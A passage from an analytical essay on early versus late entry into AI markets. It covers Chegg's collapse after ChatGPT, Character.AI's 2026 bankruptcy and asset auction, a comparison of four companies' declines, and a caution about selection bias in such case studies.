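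| Date | Chegg's share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | about $113 | The pandemic had moved classes online |
| November 2, 2021 | $32 | The shares fell 49% in a day after a weak forecast |
| Late November 2022 | about $30 | OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT |
| May 2, 2023 | $9 | The shares fell 48% in a day after Rosensweig's remark |
| End of 2024 | under $2 | Subscribers were leaving faster |

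Chegg's shares had therefore lost nearly three quarters of their value before ChatGPT existed, as students returned to classrooms and fewer Americans enrolled in college. Measuring the decline from the peak would wrongly attribute that earlier fall to AI. But the shares lost more than 90% of their remaining value after November 2022, and the subscriber figures leave little doubt that chatbots caused most of the later decline.

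A faster launch would probably not have saved Chegg, because it could charge only for what its answers offered beyond the free ones. Adding the same AI to its service didn't help, since students already had it for free. Chegg would have needed something students valued and could not get from a chatbot, but the chatbot replaced its huge library of expert answers.

Like Chegg, the language app Duolingo sold learning to individuals and used OpenAI's GPT-4. It announced its GPT-4 features in March 2023, a month before Chegg announced its own. Duolingo's paying subscribers rose from 4.2 million at the end of 2022 to 9.5 million at the end of 2024. Students can have a chatbot do their chemistry homework, but people who want to speak Spanish still have to learn it themselves. The comparison is imperfect because Duolingo was growing quickly before ChatGPT and investors later became nervous about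 it too, but it suggests that Chegg's main problem was what it sold.

Chegg also did not control its distribution. Many students found it by typing a homework question into Google. When Google began answering such questions itself with AI Overviews, Chegg lost visitors who might have become subscribers. It reported that traffic from non-subscribers was 49% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier, and sued Google the next month. Chegg has an interest in blaming Google, and some of those students had presumably switched to asking ChatGPT. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its staff.

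An earlier start might have given Chegg time to build a different business while it still had the money. But Chegg would have had to abandon profitable subscriptions before any chatbot was good enough to threaten them, which would be a hard decision for any management. The models available in 2021 also made too many mistakes to sell to students as tutors.

### Character.AI

Character.AI offered chatbots that play fictional characters, companions and celebrities. Its founders, the former Google researchers Shazeer and De Freitas, opened the service to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

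Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. An auction in early December produced two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales still need court approval.

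Together the bids come to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. According to state attorneys general cited in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the app had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The buyer won't receive the minors' accounts, so it is paying about $1.70 for each of the others, a price that also covers the brand and the models. A large early audience is evidently worth little if serving it costs more than the revenue it brings in.

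Lawsuits contributed to the collapse. Several families sued the company over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, and it settled a number of these cases in early 2026. It had also stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations, which protected them but drove away some of its keenest users. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement."

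But Character.AI's filings also describe a business that was unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to Koebler. The two causes are hard to separate, because the many claims against the company gave investors who might have covered another year of losses good reason to stay away. Size also made a difference. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took a charge of $9.89 billion for a settlement with US states over the effects of social media on teenagers, roughly 190 times the winning bids for Character.AI, and still made a profit of $9.86 billion.

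Better technology from rivals seems to have mattered less in role-play than in coding. On OpenRouter, role-play customers are among the slowest to abandon an older model. Character.AI's users were loyal by industry standards, but the company could not make enough money from them.

When Google rehired Character.AI's founders in 2024, its payment reportedly gave investors about two and a half times what their shares had been worth in 2023. An analyst judging the company in August 2024 would have counted it among the successes of early entry. By the time it went bankrupt, the company had lost its founders and many of its researchers.

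### Four causes of decline

| Company | Early or late | Main cause of decline | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in coding | Early | Programmers wanted a different kind of tool, and could switch easily | GitHub hosts the rivals' work |
| Meta, in models | Early, then late | One poor generation of models, with no paying customers to slow the loss | Advertising profits paid for a second attempt |
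| Chegg | Quick to respond | A free product replaced what it sold | Very little |
| Character.AI | Early | High costs, low revenue and lawsuits | Google's payment, for the early investors |

Timing explains only part of these outcomes. Microsoft and Character.AI were early in markets that grew enormously, but neither built the largest business in its market. Meta's late entry put it at an expensive but temporary disadvantage. Microsoft and Meta were in the strongest positions afterward, and they were the only two of these companies with large profits from other businesses.

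That pattern could easily come from the choice of cases. These four companies are famous because something dramatic happened to them, so their stories can't show how often such things happen. Suppose 100 firms enter a market early and 20 of them fail, while 100 others enter late and 40 fail. A writer who describes two failures from each group will make the risks look equal, although the late firms failed twice as often.

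The table also leaves out whole kinds of company. OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot and still has one of the largest audiences, which is better evidence for early entry than anything in the table. No one writes articles about established firms that launched a late assistant, found that nobody wanted it and dropped it, or about those that ignored AI for three years and lost nothing. A fair sample would include all the firms in each market as of, say, November 2022 and follow each of them, much as Golder and Tellis used old magazines to find forgotten pioneers.
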